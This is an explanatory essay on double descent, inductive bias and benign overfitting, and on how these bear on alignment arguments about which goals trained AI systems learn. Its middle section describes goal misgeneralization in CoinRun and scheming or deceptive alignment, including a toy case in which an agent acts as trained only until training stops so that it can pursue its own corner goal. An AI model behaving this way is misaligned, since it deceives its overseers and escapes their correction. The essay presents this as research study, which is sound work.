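# What double descent implies for inductive bias and the goals that trained AI systems learn

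## The classical view of complexity and why arguments about AI goals depend on it

Double descent is a pattern in how a machine learning model's error changes with its size. As the model grows, its error on new cases first falls, then rises to a peak around the size at which it can only just fit all its training data, and then falls again. Statisticians had long expected the first fall and the rise, but the second fall surprised most of them. Models well past the peak can fit every training example exactly, including mislabelled ones, and still predict well. Many different models fit the same examples exactly, and most of them predict badly, so to explain why a trained model predicts well, we have to explain why training produced that model rather than another. The inductive bias of the learning process is whatever determines which model training produces.

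A similar question comes up in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend. Many different goals can produce the same good behaviour in training, so the training data may not determine which one a system learns. Since 2019, writers on alignment have therefore used the theory of generalization, particularly double descent, to argue about which goals a trained system is likely to have.

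### Training error and test error

In classification, the simplest kind of machine learning problem, a program receives examples with the right answers attached and returns a rule for answering new cases. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) uses the example of a shopper who has tasted some mangoes and wants to tell good ones from bad by colour and softness. Each mango is a point in a square, and a rule marks off some region of the square as good. Such a rule is called a model, and the model class is the set of all models that the learning procedure could return. A neural network computes its answers from many adjustable parameters, called weights. Each setting of the weights gives one model, and the model class contains the models given by all possible settings.

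Training error is the share of the training examples that a model gets wrong. The shopper cares instead about the true risk, which is the probability of a mistake on a randomly picked future mango. Nobody can calculate the true risk without knowing the whole distribution of mangoes, so practitioners estimate it with the test error, the share of mistakes on examples kept out of training. The generalization gap is the true risk minus the training error.

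These definitions assume that training cases and new cases are drawn independently from the same distribution. A low test error in Groningen therefore doesn't guarantee a low error on mangoes in Manila. Sterkenburg and colleagues call this a substantial assumption about the uniformity of nature, though not one that is in doubt when people ask why large networks predict well. It is seriously in doubt when people ask what goals a trained system has learned.

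### Why data alone fix no prediction

MacKay (2003), in a textbook chapter on Occam's razor, asks for the next two numbers in the sequence −1, 3, 7, 11. The popular answer is 15 and 19, which comes from adding 4 each time. But computing −x³/11 + 9x²/11 + 23/11 from the previous number x also reproduces the sequence exactly, and it continues with −19.9 and 1043.8.

Anyone can make more rivals of this sort. The four numbers, plotted at x = 1, 2, 3 and 4, lie on the line y = 4x − 5. Adding the term c(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)(x − 4) to the line gives a curve that still passes through all four points, whatever the value of c, because the term is zero at each of them. At x = 5 the curve has the height 15 + 24c, which can be any number.

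A learner that predicts a value for x = 5 therefore needs some basis other than fit for choosing it. Mitchell (1980), in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*, uses the word "bias" for any such basis. A bias may be a restriction, such as considering only straight lines, or a preference, such as choosing the polynomial with the smallest coefficients among all those that fit. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, calls such preferences soft inductive biases. Neither kind of bias works everywhere. According to the "no free lunch" theorems, for every learning algorithm there is some distribution on which it will probably return a model with high error.

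Polson and Sokolov (2025), in *Bayesian Double Descent*, use probability to explain why 15 seems a much better answer than −19.9. If the numbers come from an arithmetic progression whose start and step are whole numbers from −50 to 50, with all pairs equally likely, there are 101² = 10,201 possible pairs. Exactly one gives the data, so the data had a probability of about 0.0001 under this hypothesis. A cubic formula with fractional coefficients can also match the data, but it has four coefficients and may allow vastly more combinations. If so, these particular numbers are even less probable under the cubic hypothesis. A family of rules that could have matched almost any sequence gets little support from matching this one. The calculation depends on spreading the probability evenly within each family, which Polson and Sokolov describe as a subjective assumption.

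### Capacity and the U-shaped curve

Statisticians call the flexibility of a whole model class its capacity. For yes-or-no classification, the usual measure is the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. It is the largest number of suitably placed points that models in the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines across the mango square can divide three points into good and bad in all eight ways, but they cannot do this for any set of four points, so their VC dimension is three. Quadratic curves have a higher capacity, and the class of all polynomial curves has infinite capacity. The number of parameters is an unreliable measure of capacity. The waves y = sin(αx) have a single parameter, α, but their capacity is infinite because a wave of the right frequency can produce any labelling of any number of suitably placed points.

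Capacity matters because a flexible class will contain models that fit the training data by luck. Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved in 1971 that finite capacity prevents this when the sample is large enough, because the training error is then, with high probability, close to the true risk for every model in the class at once, whatever the distribution. They also proved that there is no such guarantee when capacity is infinite.

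A finite class shows the arithmetic. Let the class contain N models and the training set n examples. Then with probability at least 1 − δ every model in the class satisfies

true risk ≤ training error + √[(ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2n],

a special case of a bound that Wilson sets out. For a million models, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the last term is about 0.03, so a model with no training errors will almost certainly be wrong on no more than about 3 per cent of new cases. Now take a small neural network with 100,000 weights of 32 bits each. The class has up to 2 to the power of 3,200,000 members and the last term comes to about 10.5. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound is true and useless, or "vacuous" in the jargon.

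A very small class has the opposite defect, that even its best member may be poor. Statisticians describe the tension by splitting up the expected squared error of a prediction:

expected error = noise + bias² + variance.

Bias here means the distance between the truth and the procedure's average prediction over many possible training samples. It is distinct from inductive bias. Variance is how much the prediction changes from one sample to the next.

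Polson and Sokolov illustrate bias and variance with polynomials. They draw 20 points from the wave sin(5x) between −1 and 1 and add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. The noise alone contributes 0.09 to any model's expected squared error on new noisy points. A straight line can't bend to follow the wave, so it has high bias. A polynomial of degree 5 captures the wave's main features without fitting the noise. A polynomial of degree 20 has enough coefficients to pass through every point, but it swings wildly between them. It has high variance because another 20 points would have produced quite different swings. Plotted against the degree, the test error forms a U, with underfitting on the left, overfitting on the right, and a "sweet spot" at the bottom. The classical advice was to look for that sweet spot.

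### Two rules of simplicity

One way to reach the sweet spot is to choose a small model class in advance. Another is explicit regularization, which allows a large class but adds a penalty. Weight decay, a common method for neural networks, minimizes the training error plus λ times the sum of the squared weights. A larger λ leads to smaller weights but a worse fit to the training data. Vapnik's version, structural risk minimization, orders model classes by increasing capacity and selects the model with the lowest sum of training error and a penalty that grows with its class's capacity.

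Sterkenburg and colleagues condense the classical theory into two rules. First, to guarantee a small generalization gap, a learner must keep its model class simple. Second, if the class is complex, the learner must balance fit against simplicity, and the guarantee is then stronger for models from simpler subclasses. Researchers dispute whether these rules still hold, given experience with large networks.

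The classical rules are about classes of models rather than individual models. The length of the list is the only thing about the models that affects the bound above, so the bound is the same for a thousand straight lines as for a thousand squiggles, provided that somebody fixed the list before seeing the data. The rules also don't assume that the world is simple, since the theorems behind them hold for every distribution. The simplicity of a single model is harder to define. One measure is description length, the number of bits needed to specify the model in a given language, but changing the language can change which models have short descriptions. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that links the simplicity of individual models to good prediction as firmly as capacity is linked to it. Arguments about the goals of AI systems nearly always appeal to the simplicity of individual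 goals or algorithms, so the classical rules are not enough to support them.

### From curves to goals

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment, and training adjusts it towards behaviour that earns more reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues used a video game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin, which is the only way to earn points. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

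An agent that pursues the coin and an agent that pursues the right-hand end do equally well on every one of these levels. More levels of the same kind would not distinguish them, and neither would a held-out test set, since the coin lies by the wall there too. The two agents can have the same training error, the same test error and no generalization gap, so neither counts as a failure under the classical theory. They behave differently only when somebody moves the coin. In that test, the trained agents mostly ran on to the end of the level. Shah and colleagues (2022) reproduced this result in *Goal Misgeneralization*.

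Training can leave a system's goal ambiguous even when the environment shows what is being rewarded. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a button that turns on a lamp after ten seconds, where the system is rewarded for the light. The delay shows that the reward comes from the lamp rather than the button press. But a system that values light and a system that values pressing buttons would both press the button as often as they can, and because training selects on behavior, it doesn't favor either one.

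A proxy goal is one that agrees with the intended goal in training and departs from it elsewhere, as reaching the wall does. Goal misgeneralization is competent pursuit of a proxy goal after a distribution shift, which is a difference between the situations a system was trained in and those it is used in. An agent that just falls into pits on unfamiliar levels doesn't count, because it isn't acting competently. A learned optimizer, which Hubinger and colleagues call a "mesa-optimizer", is a trained model that itself searches through possible actions or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. Good results are not enough to show that a system is an optimizer, since a bottle cap keeps water in very reliably without searching for anything. Scheming, or deceptive alignment, is behaving well in training as a means to a different, longer-term goal. Carlsmith (2023),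 in *Scheming AIs*, limits the word to systems that do so in order to gain power later for themselves or other AIs.

A toy case from Hubinger and colleagues shows how a schemer can fit its training data. An agent goes through the same grid five times. The developers reward it for reaching corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B in as many of the five runs as possible. Training can alter the agent only after each of the first two runs. If the agent goes to B in the first run, training replaces its objective and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in the first two runs and to B in the other three, it reaches B three times. An agent that understood this would go to A throughout training, just as an agent with the intended goal would.

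According to Langosco and colleagues, goal misgeneralization requires training varied enough to produce robust skills and a proxy that correlates with the intended goal during training but not afterwards. They consider both conditions so common that whether misgeneralization occurs depends mostly on the inductive biases of the model and the training algorithm.

### Three claims about simplicity and goals

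If inductive bias determines which goals neural networks learn, and that bias is towards simplicity, then it should matter which goals are simple. People have drawn incompatible conclusions from this.

**Simplicity favours the intended goal.** On this view, the intended goal is the simplest account of what training rewards, so a learner that finds simple patterns in images should find this goal too. Carlsmith offers some points in support of this claim without endorsing it. The rewarded goal may be as simple as getting gold coins, and a capable model will need concepts such as honesty to understand the world anyway, so adopting one of them as a goal may add very little complexity. A simple goal need not be safe, since what developers reward can differ from what they want.

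**Simplicity favours a proxy or a schemer.** Hubinger and colleagues reason that proxy goals greatly outnumber the intended goal, so some of them will probably have shorter descriptions. They illustrate this with human evolution. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later, whereas an aversion to pain is simple to specify and works well enough. The argument for schemers is that many long-term goals would give a system reason to behave well in training, so a process that selects for simplicity has many to choose from. Hubinger and colleagues also expect simplicity to favour learned optimizers in the first place, because a general method for solving mazes can be shorter than a list of all the turns in one long maze.

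**Enough data makes inductive bias irrelevant only between hypotheses that assign different probabilities to the data.** Hubinger (2019), in the post *Inductive biases stick around*, reports having heard that enough data always makes it irrelevant, and rejects the claim. The claim comes from Bayesian statistics, where a learner starts with prior odds between hypotheses and multiplies them by a factor for each new observation. Suppose the odds against the true hypothesis are 1,000 to 1 and each example is twice as probable if it is true. After 20 examples, the odds have changed by a factor of about a million, to roughly 1,000 to 1 in favour, and the prior hardly matters. The coin and wall hypotheses assign the same probability to the data on every training level, so the factor is always 1 and the odds don't change.

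A commenter on Hubinger's post pointed out another ambiguity in "enough data". Inductive bias should matter less if the dataset grows while the model stays the same size, but more if the model grows while the dataset stays the same, because the same amount of information then has to single out one model from a larger class.

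## Random labels and the double descent curve, 2017 to 2019

By the mid-2010s, the best neural networks for classifying images often had far more weights than training images. The classical rules did not guarantee that such networks would predict well. An experiment presented at a conference in 2017 ruled out, for several standard networks, the one explanation these rules left for why they did. That explanation, as Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, is that training may only ever reach a small part of the nominal model class, and that part could have low capacity.

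### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, worked mainly with CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. They trained each network on the true labels, then trained it from scratch on a copy of the data in which they had replaced every label with a random one. A network can fit random labels only by memorizing them, because nothing in a picture helps to predict its label. On test images, a network trained this way should do no better than guessing, which is right 10 per cent of the time.

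Zhang and colleagues trained the networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error on one small batch of examples at a time. They used the same settings for the random labels. The networks fitted these labels almost perfectly, and training took longer only by a small constant factor. The regularizers in the table are weight decay and random cropping, which adds shifted versions of the training images.

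| Network | Weights | Test accuracy on true labels, regularizers on | Test accuracy on true labels, regularizers off | Training accuracy on random labels | Test accuracy after random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 89.05% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 81.22% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 53.35% (weight decay only) | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |

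"Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization" repeated the random-label test on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. A larger network, Inception V3, learned 95.20 per cent of the random labels. On the true labels, its test accuracy was 77.84 per cent with all regularizers on and 59.80 per cent with all of them off. Regularization helped, but 59.80 per cent is still about 600 times the accuracy of random guessing. Adding altered copies of the training images, with no other regularizer, raised the accuracy to 72.95 per cent. These copies build in the knowledge that shifting an image slightly doesn't change what it shows.

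Low capacity can't explain both results, because a bound based on capacity is the same whichever model training returns. With its regularizers off, the small Inception network had a gap between training and test accuracy of about 14 points on the true labels and about 90 points on the random ones. A bound that holds in both cases has to allow for 90 points, so it doesn't explain why the gap was only 14 on the true labels. Restricting the class to models that training can reach doesn't help, because it still includes one that fits the random labels perfectly. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can reproduce any labels on n examples with d inputs each. For the CIFAR-10 training set, with images cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, that is about 102,000 weights, far fewer than any network in the table has.

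The experiment does not rule out explanations that depend on the labels. For example, training might produce a simple model when one fits the labels, and a complicated model only when none does. When Zhang and colleagues randomized only some of the labels, the networks still fitted all of them, and the test error rose steadily with the share of random labels instead of jumping to chance level. The networks had evidently learned the remaining pattern and memorized the exceptions. But Zhang and colleagues knew of no formal measure by which these huge models were simple.

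### The second descent

If an exact fit can be harmless, it is unclear whether the classical U-shaped curve still holds. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) kept the U and extended the curve by increasing the size of several kinds of model well beyond the interpolation threshold, where a model is just large enough to fit all its training data. They named the resulting shape "double descent".

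Their clearest case was a simplified two-layer network. They set the first layer at random and left it fixed, so each of its N units computed an arbitrary wave-like feature of the image. They fitted only the N coefficients that combine these features into an answer, using 10,000 images of handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. As N grew, the test error traced the usual U and then climbed to a peak at N = 10,000, where the model could not classify new digits at all. With more features the error fell again, eventually below the bottom of the U. The best model was the limit with infinitely many features, which can be computed directly. Photographs, house numbers, speech recordings and newsgroup posts gave similar curves.

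Past the threshold, infinitely many settings of the coefficients fit the data exactly, and Belkin and colleagues always chose the minimum-norm solution, the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. The norm of this solution was also highest at the threshold and fell as they added features. When they fitted a curve through ten points, the scaled norm was about 695 with 40 random features and about 159 with 4,000, and the second curve looked much smoother. They argue that a larger class contains more exact fits, so the smoothest of them can be smoother. On this account, the capacity of the class increases while the model that training selects from it becomes simpler, meaning that it has a lower norm.

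They also trained networks with one hidden layer on 4,000 MNIST images. The error peaked at about 40,000 parameters, the number of images times the number of classes, which such a network reaches with about 50 hidden units. Their third kind of model was the decision tree, which sorts inputs by a series of simple questions and gives an answer at each final branch, or leaf. They added leaves to a tree until it fitted the data, then added more trees and averaged their answers, and the error fell, rose and fell again.

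Belkin and colleagues suggest several reasons why people had missed the second descent. Classical statistics mostly used small, fixed sets of features. When statisticians used richer models, they nearly always regularized them, which flattens the peak. The peak is also narrow, so someone who tries only a few network sizes can easily skip it.

### Did size cause the second descent?

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who summarized new work in the Alignment Newsletter, at first found this evidence unconvincing. Shah objected that in all three cases something other than size changes at the threshold, and that this change could explain the improvement.

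The objection is strongest for the decision trees. The horizontal axis shows the number of leaves below the threshold and the number of trees above it. Averaging many models was already well known to reduce error, so the improvement may have nothing to do with passing the threshold.

Below the threshold, Belkin and colleagues started each neural network from the trained weights of the next smaller one, because small networks trained from scratch often got stuck and gave erratic results. Above it, they started from random weights. They also tried random weights for every network and considered the double descent "still clearly discernible", but Shah thought the remaining peak looked like it could be noise. By Shah's reading of the graphs, test accuracy at the threshold was about 80 per cent with reused weights and about 85 per cent without, so reusing weights had caused at least part of the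 peak.

Shah pointed out that in the random-feature models, the preference for a small norm takes effect only past the threshold. This is true, but it is a weaker objection. Below the threshold, there is normally only one best-fitting setting of the coefficients, so a preference among equally good settings has no effect. Belkin and colleagues note that SGD started from zero finds the minimum-norm solution in these models even though no one specifies that preference. The same procedure can therefore produce both halves of the curve.

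### Forerunners since 1989

The random-feature result also had precedents. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020), a letter to the journal that published the work of Belkin and colleagues, traces the pattern back to 1989. That year, Vallet and co-workers fitted minimum-norm linear models to artificial data and found double descent as they varied the number of examples instead of the number of parameters. Physicists who studied learning often plotted error against the ratio of examples to parameters, and in 1990 Opper and colleagues proved that, in certain settings, the error falls as this ratio moves away from 1, where it peaks. In 1998 Skurichina and Duin showed that adding purely random features to the inputs of a linear classifier at the peak can improve its performance. In 2000 Duin published curves from real data that look much like those of 2018.

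This older work also shows that the peak is not universal. The linear support vector machine, which separates two classes by the widest possible margin, improved steadily in the same experiments. Loog and colleagues credit Belkin and colleagues with going well beyond linear models, to two-layer networks and forests of trees. Belkin and colleagues themselves cite earlier observations in networks. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) lists Advani and Saxe (2017) and Spigler and colleagues (2018) among the precursors.

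### Effective model complexity

None of this settled whether the deep networks in everyday use have such a peak, or where it would be. The rule that worked for small networks on MNIST implied that an exact fit to ImageNet might take a billion parameters. But Zhang and colleagues had already trained Inception V3, which has far fewer, to fit 99.53 per cent of ImageNet's true training labels.

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, therefore measured complexity by what a training procedure can fit in practice. Its effective model complexity (EMC) is the largest number of examples on which it reaches almost no training error:

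EMC = max { n : average training error on n examples ≤ ε }.

"Deep Double Descent" (2019) defines the effective model complexity (EMC) of a training procedure as the largest number of samples it can fit with an average training error of at most ε, which is set at 0.1 by rule of thumb. Widening the network or training it for longer raises the EMC. Wrong labels lower it because they are harder to fit. The VC dimension doesn't depend on the labels or the training time, so it can't predict a peak in test error that moves when either changes.

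Nakkiran and colleagues' hypothesis compares the EMC with n, the number of training examples. If the EMC is well below or well above n, raising the EMC lowers the test error. If the two are about equal, raising the EMC may lower or increase the test error. Nakkiran and colleagues call the hypothesis informal. They have no principled way to choose ε, no definition of "well below" or "well above", and no full account of how wide the critical zone is. The hypothesis identifies where the test error can peak, but it doesn't predict whether a peak will occur or how high it will be.

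### Model size, training time and more data

The experiments in "Deep Double Descent" (2019) used ResNet18, an image classifier with 18 layers, convolutional networks with five layers, and transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, trained to translate. The image data were CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. In many runs, the researchers added label noise by randomly giving between 5 and 20 per cent of the images a wrong label before training.

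"Deep Double Descent" reports results from ResNet18s of many widths, trained on CIFAR-10 with 15 per cent label noise for 4,000 epochs (passes through the training data). As width increased, the test error fell, rose to a peak around the width at which the training error approached zero, and fell again up to the standard width of 64. The learning method was the same at every width, so Shah's objections don't apply here. Adding label noise, training images or altered copies of the images makes the data harder to fit, and each of these changes moved the peak towards larger models, as the hypothesis predicts.

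With 20 per cent label noise, the test error of a large ResNet18 fell, rose and fell again during a single training run. The error of a medium-sized network, which could only just fit the data by the end of training, followed the classical U-shaped curve, and the error of a small network kept falling. In some runs with 10 per cent label noise, the final error was lower than the first minimum, so stopping when the error began to rise would have produced a worse model.

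Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026), in *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, trained three fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 with 30 per cent of the labels wrong, and tracked the correctly and wrongly labelled images separately. The largest network, which had six hidden layers, learned the correct labels in the first 100 epochs. It then learned the wrong ones, and its test loss, a graded measure of error, rose until about epoch 7,000. The loss then fell again, even though the network kept fitting the wrong labels. The two smaller networks fitted both kinds of label about as well by the end, but their test loss showed no second descent in a million epochs, so fitting the noise is not enough to cause one.

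More training data lowers the whole error curve, but it also moves the peak to the right, since a larger dataset takes a larger model to fit. For a model just past the old peak, these two effects work against each other. In the five-layer networks, they roughly cancelled out over a range of sizes, where training on four times as many images brought no improvement. In the German-to-English transformers, the shift was sometimes the larger effect, and some models did worse on test sentences after training on 18,000 examples than after training on 4,000. This happened only when training ran to completion, and more data always helped when training was stopped at the best moment.

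Shah wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that these experiments "convinced me that I was wrong" and that there was a real effect, but noted that the label noise made the settings unlike the normal use of neural networks.

### How much depends on label noise

The reservation about noise is serious because the effect is much weaker without it. On CIFAR-10 with its original labels, Nakkiran and colleagues found no peak over model size in three of their four standard set-ups, only a plateau where the error stopped improving for a while. The exception was a five-layer network trained with the Adam optimizer and without altered copies of the images. CIFAR-100 and both translation tasks did show a peak without added noise, though Shah describes the noise-free peaks as quite small. None of the noise-free set-ups showed double descent over training time.

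*When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021) tested ResNet18s trained on CIFAR-10 with 0 to 10 per cent label noise, averaging results over ten runs per setting. It found no double descent over training time at any width below 2.5 per cent noise, but strong double descent above that level in networks of standard width or wider. The study left out CIFAR-100 because its original labels are much noisier and more ambiguous than those of CIFAR-10. The peak that Nakkiran and colleagues found on CIFAR-100 "without label noise" may therefore be partly due to labelling mistakes already in the data.

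Nakkiran and colleagues think that noise is only one source of a more general mismatch between the data and what the model class can express. They imagine labels that follow a fixed rule but look random to the network. Such labels contain no noise, since someone who knew the rule could predict them all, but the network would have to treat them as noise and would have the same peak. Results from linear regression support this view. According to ICLR Blogposts' *Double Descent Demystified*, missing features or a curved relationship can cause a peak there just as noise can, and three real datasets with no added noise all had one.

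### Language models and diffusion models

Studies of how large models' performance changes with size have generally not found double descent. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) cites two such studies of language models and one of vision transformers, and suggests this may be because methods like early stopping tend to remove the peak. A model that never comes close to fitting its data exactly also stays to the left of the peak. Belkin and colleagues expected the classical curve to remain the better guide for such models.

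Diffusion models, which generate images, do have a peak, but past it, oversized models tend in practice to memorize and reproduce their training pictures. To train a diffusion model, developers add random noise to real pictures and fit a network to predict the noise. The trained model can then start from pure noise and remove it step by step until a new picture appears. The memorization occurs even though predicting the noise is a regression problem, much like those in which an exact fit turned out to be harmless.

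In *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (2026), Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues trained networks with about 29,000 to 240 million parameters on small greyscale photographs of celebrities' faces, pairing each photograph with a fixed number of noise patterns. As the networks grew, the test loss fell, rose to a peak and fell again. The peak came roughly where the number of parameters equalled the number of photographs times the noise patterns per photograph times the pixels per photograph. With 2,048 photographs of 1,024 pixels and eight noise patterns each, that is about 17 million parameters. But the second descent levelled off above the first minimum, so the fully trained network with the lowest test loss was a small one that didn't fit its data exactly.

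The networks past the peak generalized to new noise on the training photographs, which they predicted very well, but they did much worse on new photographs. The noisy versions of a photograph form a cluster around it, and the best possible predictor for such clusters pulls every noisy image back towards the training photographs. Urfin and colleagues conclude that the inductive bias that makes overfitting harmless elsewhere also operates fully here, but leads the networks to memorize the training set. In a simplified model that they solved mathematically, the second descent went below the first minimum when each example had a single noise pattern, but with two patterns the harm from overfitting was already visible.

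Developers normally use far more than two noise patterns per picture. Two well-known diffusion models used about 2,000, which would put the peak at enormous model sizes. In the simplified model, however, the test loss begins to rise at a much smaller size, which doesn't depend on the number of noise patterns. If large diffusion models behave the same way, their developers would see only the rise. This remains a prediction, because Urfin and colleagues tested a single dataset and networks much smaller than the leading ones. They also found that stopping training early removed the peak in the test loss, and that the largest networks then had the lowest loss.

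## Why the error peaks and when fitting noise is harmless

Linear regression has the same peak and second descent as the larger models, and a case with two weights is small enough to work out by hand. The model multiplies each input by a weight learned in training and adds up the results.

### A peak made by two examples

Suppose the true weights are (1, 1), so the correct label is the sum of the two inputs. One training example has the inputs (−1, 3), and noise has changed its label from 2 to 3. Another has the inputs (0, 1), and noise has changed its label from 1 to 0. Only the weights (−3, 0) fit both examples, because fitting the second means the second weight must be 0, and fitting the first then means the first weight must be −3.

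The squared distance from (−3, 0) to the true weights is 4² + 1² = 17. If new inputs are independent, with mean zero and variance one, this is also the model's expected squared prediction error, excluding noise in the new labels. A model that always predicted zero would have an error of only 2.

If we drop the example (0, 1), infinitely many pairs of weights fit the remaining one. The minimum-norm solution is (−0.3, 0.9), and its squared distance from the truth is 1.7, a tenth of the error with both examples. Adding an example to the original two also reduces the error. If the third example has inputs (1, 0) and the correct label 1, no pair of weights fits all three exactly, and the best fit is about (0.64, 1.09), with a squared distance of 0.14. The error is therefore 1.7 with one example, 17 with two and 0.14 with three, so it peaks where the number of examples equals the number of weights.

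The case with one example also shows why gradient descent (SGD with every example in each batch) finds the minimum-norm solution when it starts at zero. Each step adds multiples of the training inputs to the weights. With the single example (−1, 3), the weights can move only along the line through zero and (−1, 3), and the only exact fit on that line is (−0.3, 0.9). Every other exact fit adds a nonzero multiple t of (3, 1), which is at right angles to the input, and so has a larger squared norm, 0.9 + 10t². *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) proves the result for any linear regression if the steps are small enough. If gradient descent started at (3, 1) instead, it would end at (2.7, 1.9), because no step changes the part of the weights at right angles to the inputs.

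### Where the error comes from

With one example, 1.6 of the 1.7 error arises because the example contains no information about the direction (3, 1). The other 0.1 comes from noise in the label. With both examples, no direction is missing, and the entire error of 17 comes from noise.

Noise does so much damage there because the two inputs point in nearly the same direction, only 18 degrees apart. Their labels contain opposite errors, and the weights have to move a long way to produce such different answers for such similar inputs. *Double Descent Demystified*, from ICLR Blogposts, puts this in a general formula. For a new input x, the part of the prediction error due to noise is a sum over directions:

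Σ (1/σ) × (size of x along the direction) × (size of the noise along the matching pattern of labels).

Here σ is a singular value of the table of training inputs and measures how much the inputs vary along the direction. In the two-example case, the singular values are 3.30 and 0.30. The noise component matching the smaller value is about 1.25, and dividing it by 0.30 gives an error of about 4.1 in the weights. The square of this error makes up almost all of the 17.

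The formula implies that a peak needs three things at once: a direction in which the training inputs hardly vary, new inputs that do vary in that direction, and labels that the best possible linear model can't reproduce. In the post's tests on one artificial and three real datasets, the peak shrank or disappeared when the smallest singular values were set to zero, when the test inputs had no component outside the leading directions, or when the best linear model's own predictions replaced the labels.

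Very small singular values are most likely at the interpolation threshold. The first example varies in a new direction. Each later example overlaps with earlier ones and so adds less that is new, and the last one before the threshold usually adds very little. Examples beyond the threshold add variation in directions the data already cover, so the smallest singular value grows again.

With fewer examples than weights, the error also includes whatever the directions missing from the training data would have contributed to the prediction. This part can be large even far from the peak. In the post's life expectancy data, the error stayed high on the overparameterized side, while in the other three datasets it fell to a low level.

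### The error for any number of parameters

Hastie and colleagues calculated the error for large problems. In their simplest case, the inputs are independent with variance one, the squares of the true weights add up to r², and the noise has variance s². Let g be the number of parameters per training example. As the problem grows with g fixed, the error of the minimum-norm solution, again leaving aside noise in new labels, approaches

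- s²g/(1 − g) when g is below 1,
- r²(1 − 1/g) + s²/(g − 1) when g is above 1.

Both formulas go to infinity as g approaches 1. When g > 1, the first term is the error from missing directions, which grows with g, and the second is the error from noise, which shrinks as g grows. The table uses r² = 1 and s² = 0.25, and its last column gives the sum of the squared fitted weights.

| Parameters per example | Error from missing directions | Error from noise | Total error | Squared norm of the solution |
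|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 2.50 | 2.59 | 3.41 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.93 | 0.13 |

The second descent does occur here, but the error doesn't become very low. Always predicting zero gives an error of 1, and an overparameterized model beats that only if it has more than 4/3 parameters per example. Its lowest error is 0.75, at two parameters per example (g = 2). Any model with fewer than 0.75 parameters per example has a lower error than that.

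The last column shows that a low norm is not good in itself, whether or not it should be called simplicity. Between g = 2 and g = 10, the norm falls to about a sixth of its value at g = 2, while the error rises. The true weights have a squared norm of 1, and the solution at g = 10 is much too small. Spreading the fit over more weights suppresses the signal as well as the noise.

Overparameterized models do best in other versions of the problem. If the small model lacks some of the relevant inputs, adding parameters also adds information, and Hastie and colleagues found that the lowest error can then lie past the threshold. This happens more reliably when the inputs are all noisy measurements of a few underlying quantities that determine the label. Each new input then adds a little information about those quantities, and for natural choices of the settings the error keeps falling no matter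 how many inputs the model has.

These cases also differ in whether explicit regularization helps. Ridge regression is weight decay applied to linear regression. In the two-example problem, adding the sum of the squared weights to the squared training error lowers the error from 17 to about 2.2. When the inputs are independent and equally variable, ridge regression with the best penalty has a lower error than the exact fit at every value of g. With many noisy measurements of a few quantities, the best penalty shrinks to zero in very overparameterized models, so the exact fit is as good as the best ridge fit.

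The minimum-norm solution predicts well when the signal lies in directions where the inputs vary strongly, because small weights are enough to express it. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) illustrates this by fitting curves with Legendre polynomials, a standard family with one polynomial of each degree. Between −1 and 1, the polynomial of degree 10 has a mean square of 1/21. A degree-10 component with a mean square of 1 therefore adds 21 to the squared norm, while a constant of the same size adds only 1. The minimum-norm fit therefore uses low degrees where it can and high degrees mainly for the leftover noise. When Lavie and colleagues rescaled the polynomials to change the strength of this preference, the results changed only above the threshold. Even there, the exact strength mattered much less than the number of parameters does for a small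 model.

### When noise does little harm

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when the minimum-norm solution can fit noisy labels exactly and still predict nearly as well as the true weights. The answer depends on how the variance of the inputs is spread over different directions. Call the variances λ₁, λ₂, λ₃ and so on, from largest to smallest, and set aside the k strongest directions. Two "effective ranks" then measure how many weak directions remain, counting unequal ones for less:

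smaller effective rank = (λₖ₊₁ + λₖ₊₂ + …) / λₖ₊₁

larger effective rank, R = (λₖ₊₁ + λₖ₊₂ + …)² / (λₖ₊₁² + λₖ₊₂² + …)

If all the weak directions have the same variance, both ranks are simply the number of weak directions.

For n examples, the theorem takes k to be the smallest number for which the smaller effective rank is at least b × n, where b is a constant greater than 1 that the theorem leaves unspecified. If no such k exists, or if it is too large a fraction of n, the expected error from noise is at least a fixed share of the noise variance s². Otherwise it is, up to a constant factor,

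s² × (k/n + n/R).

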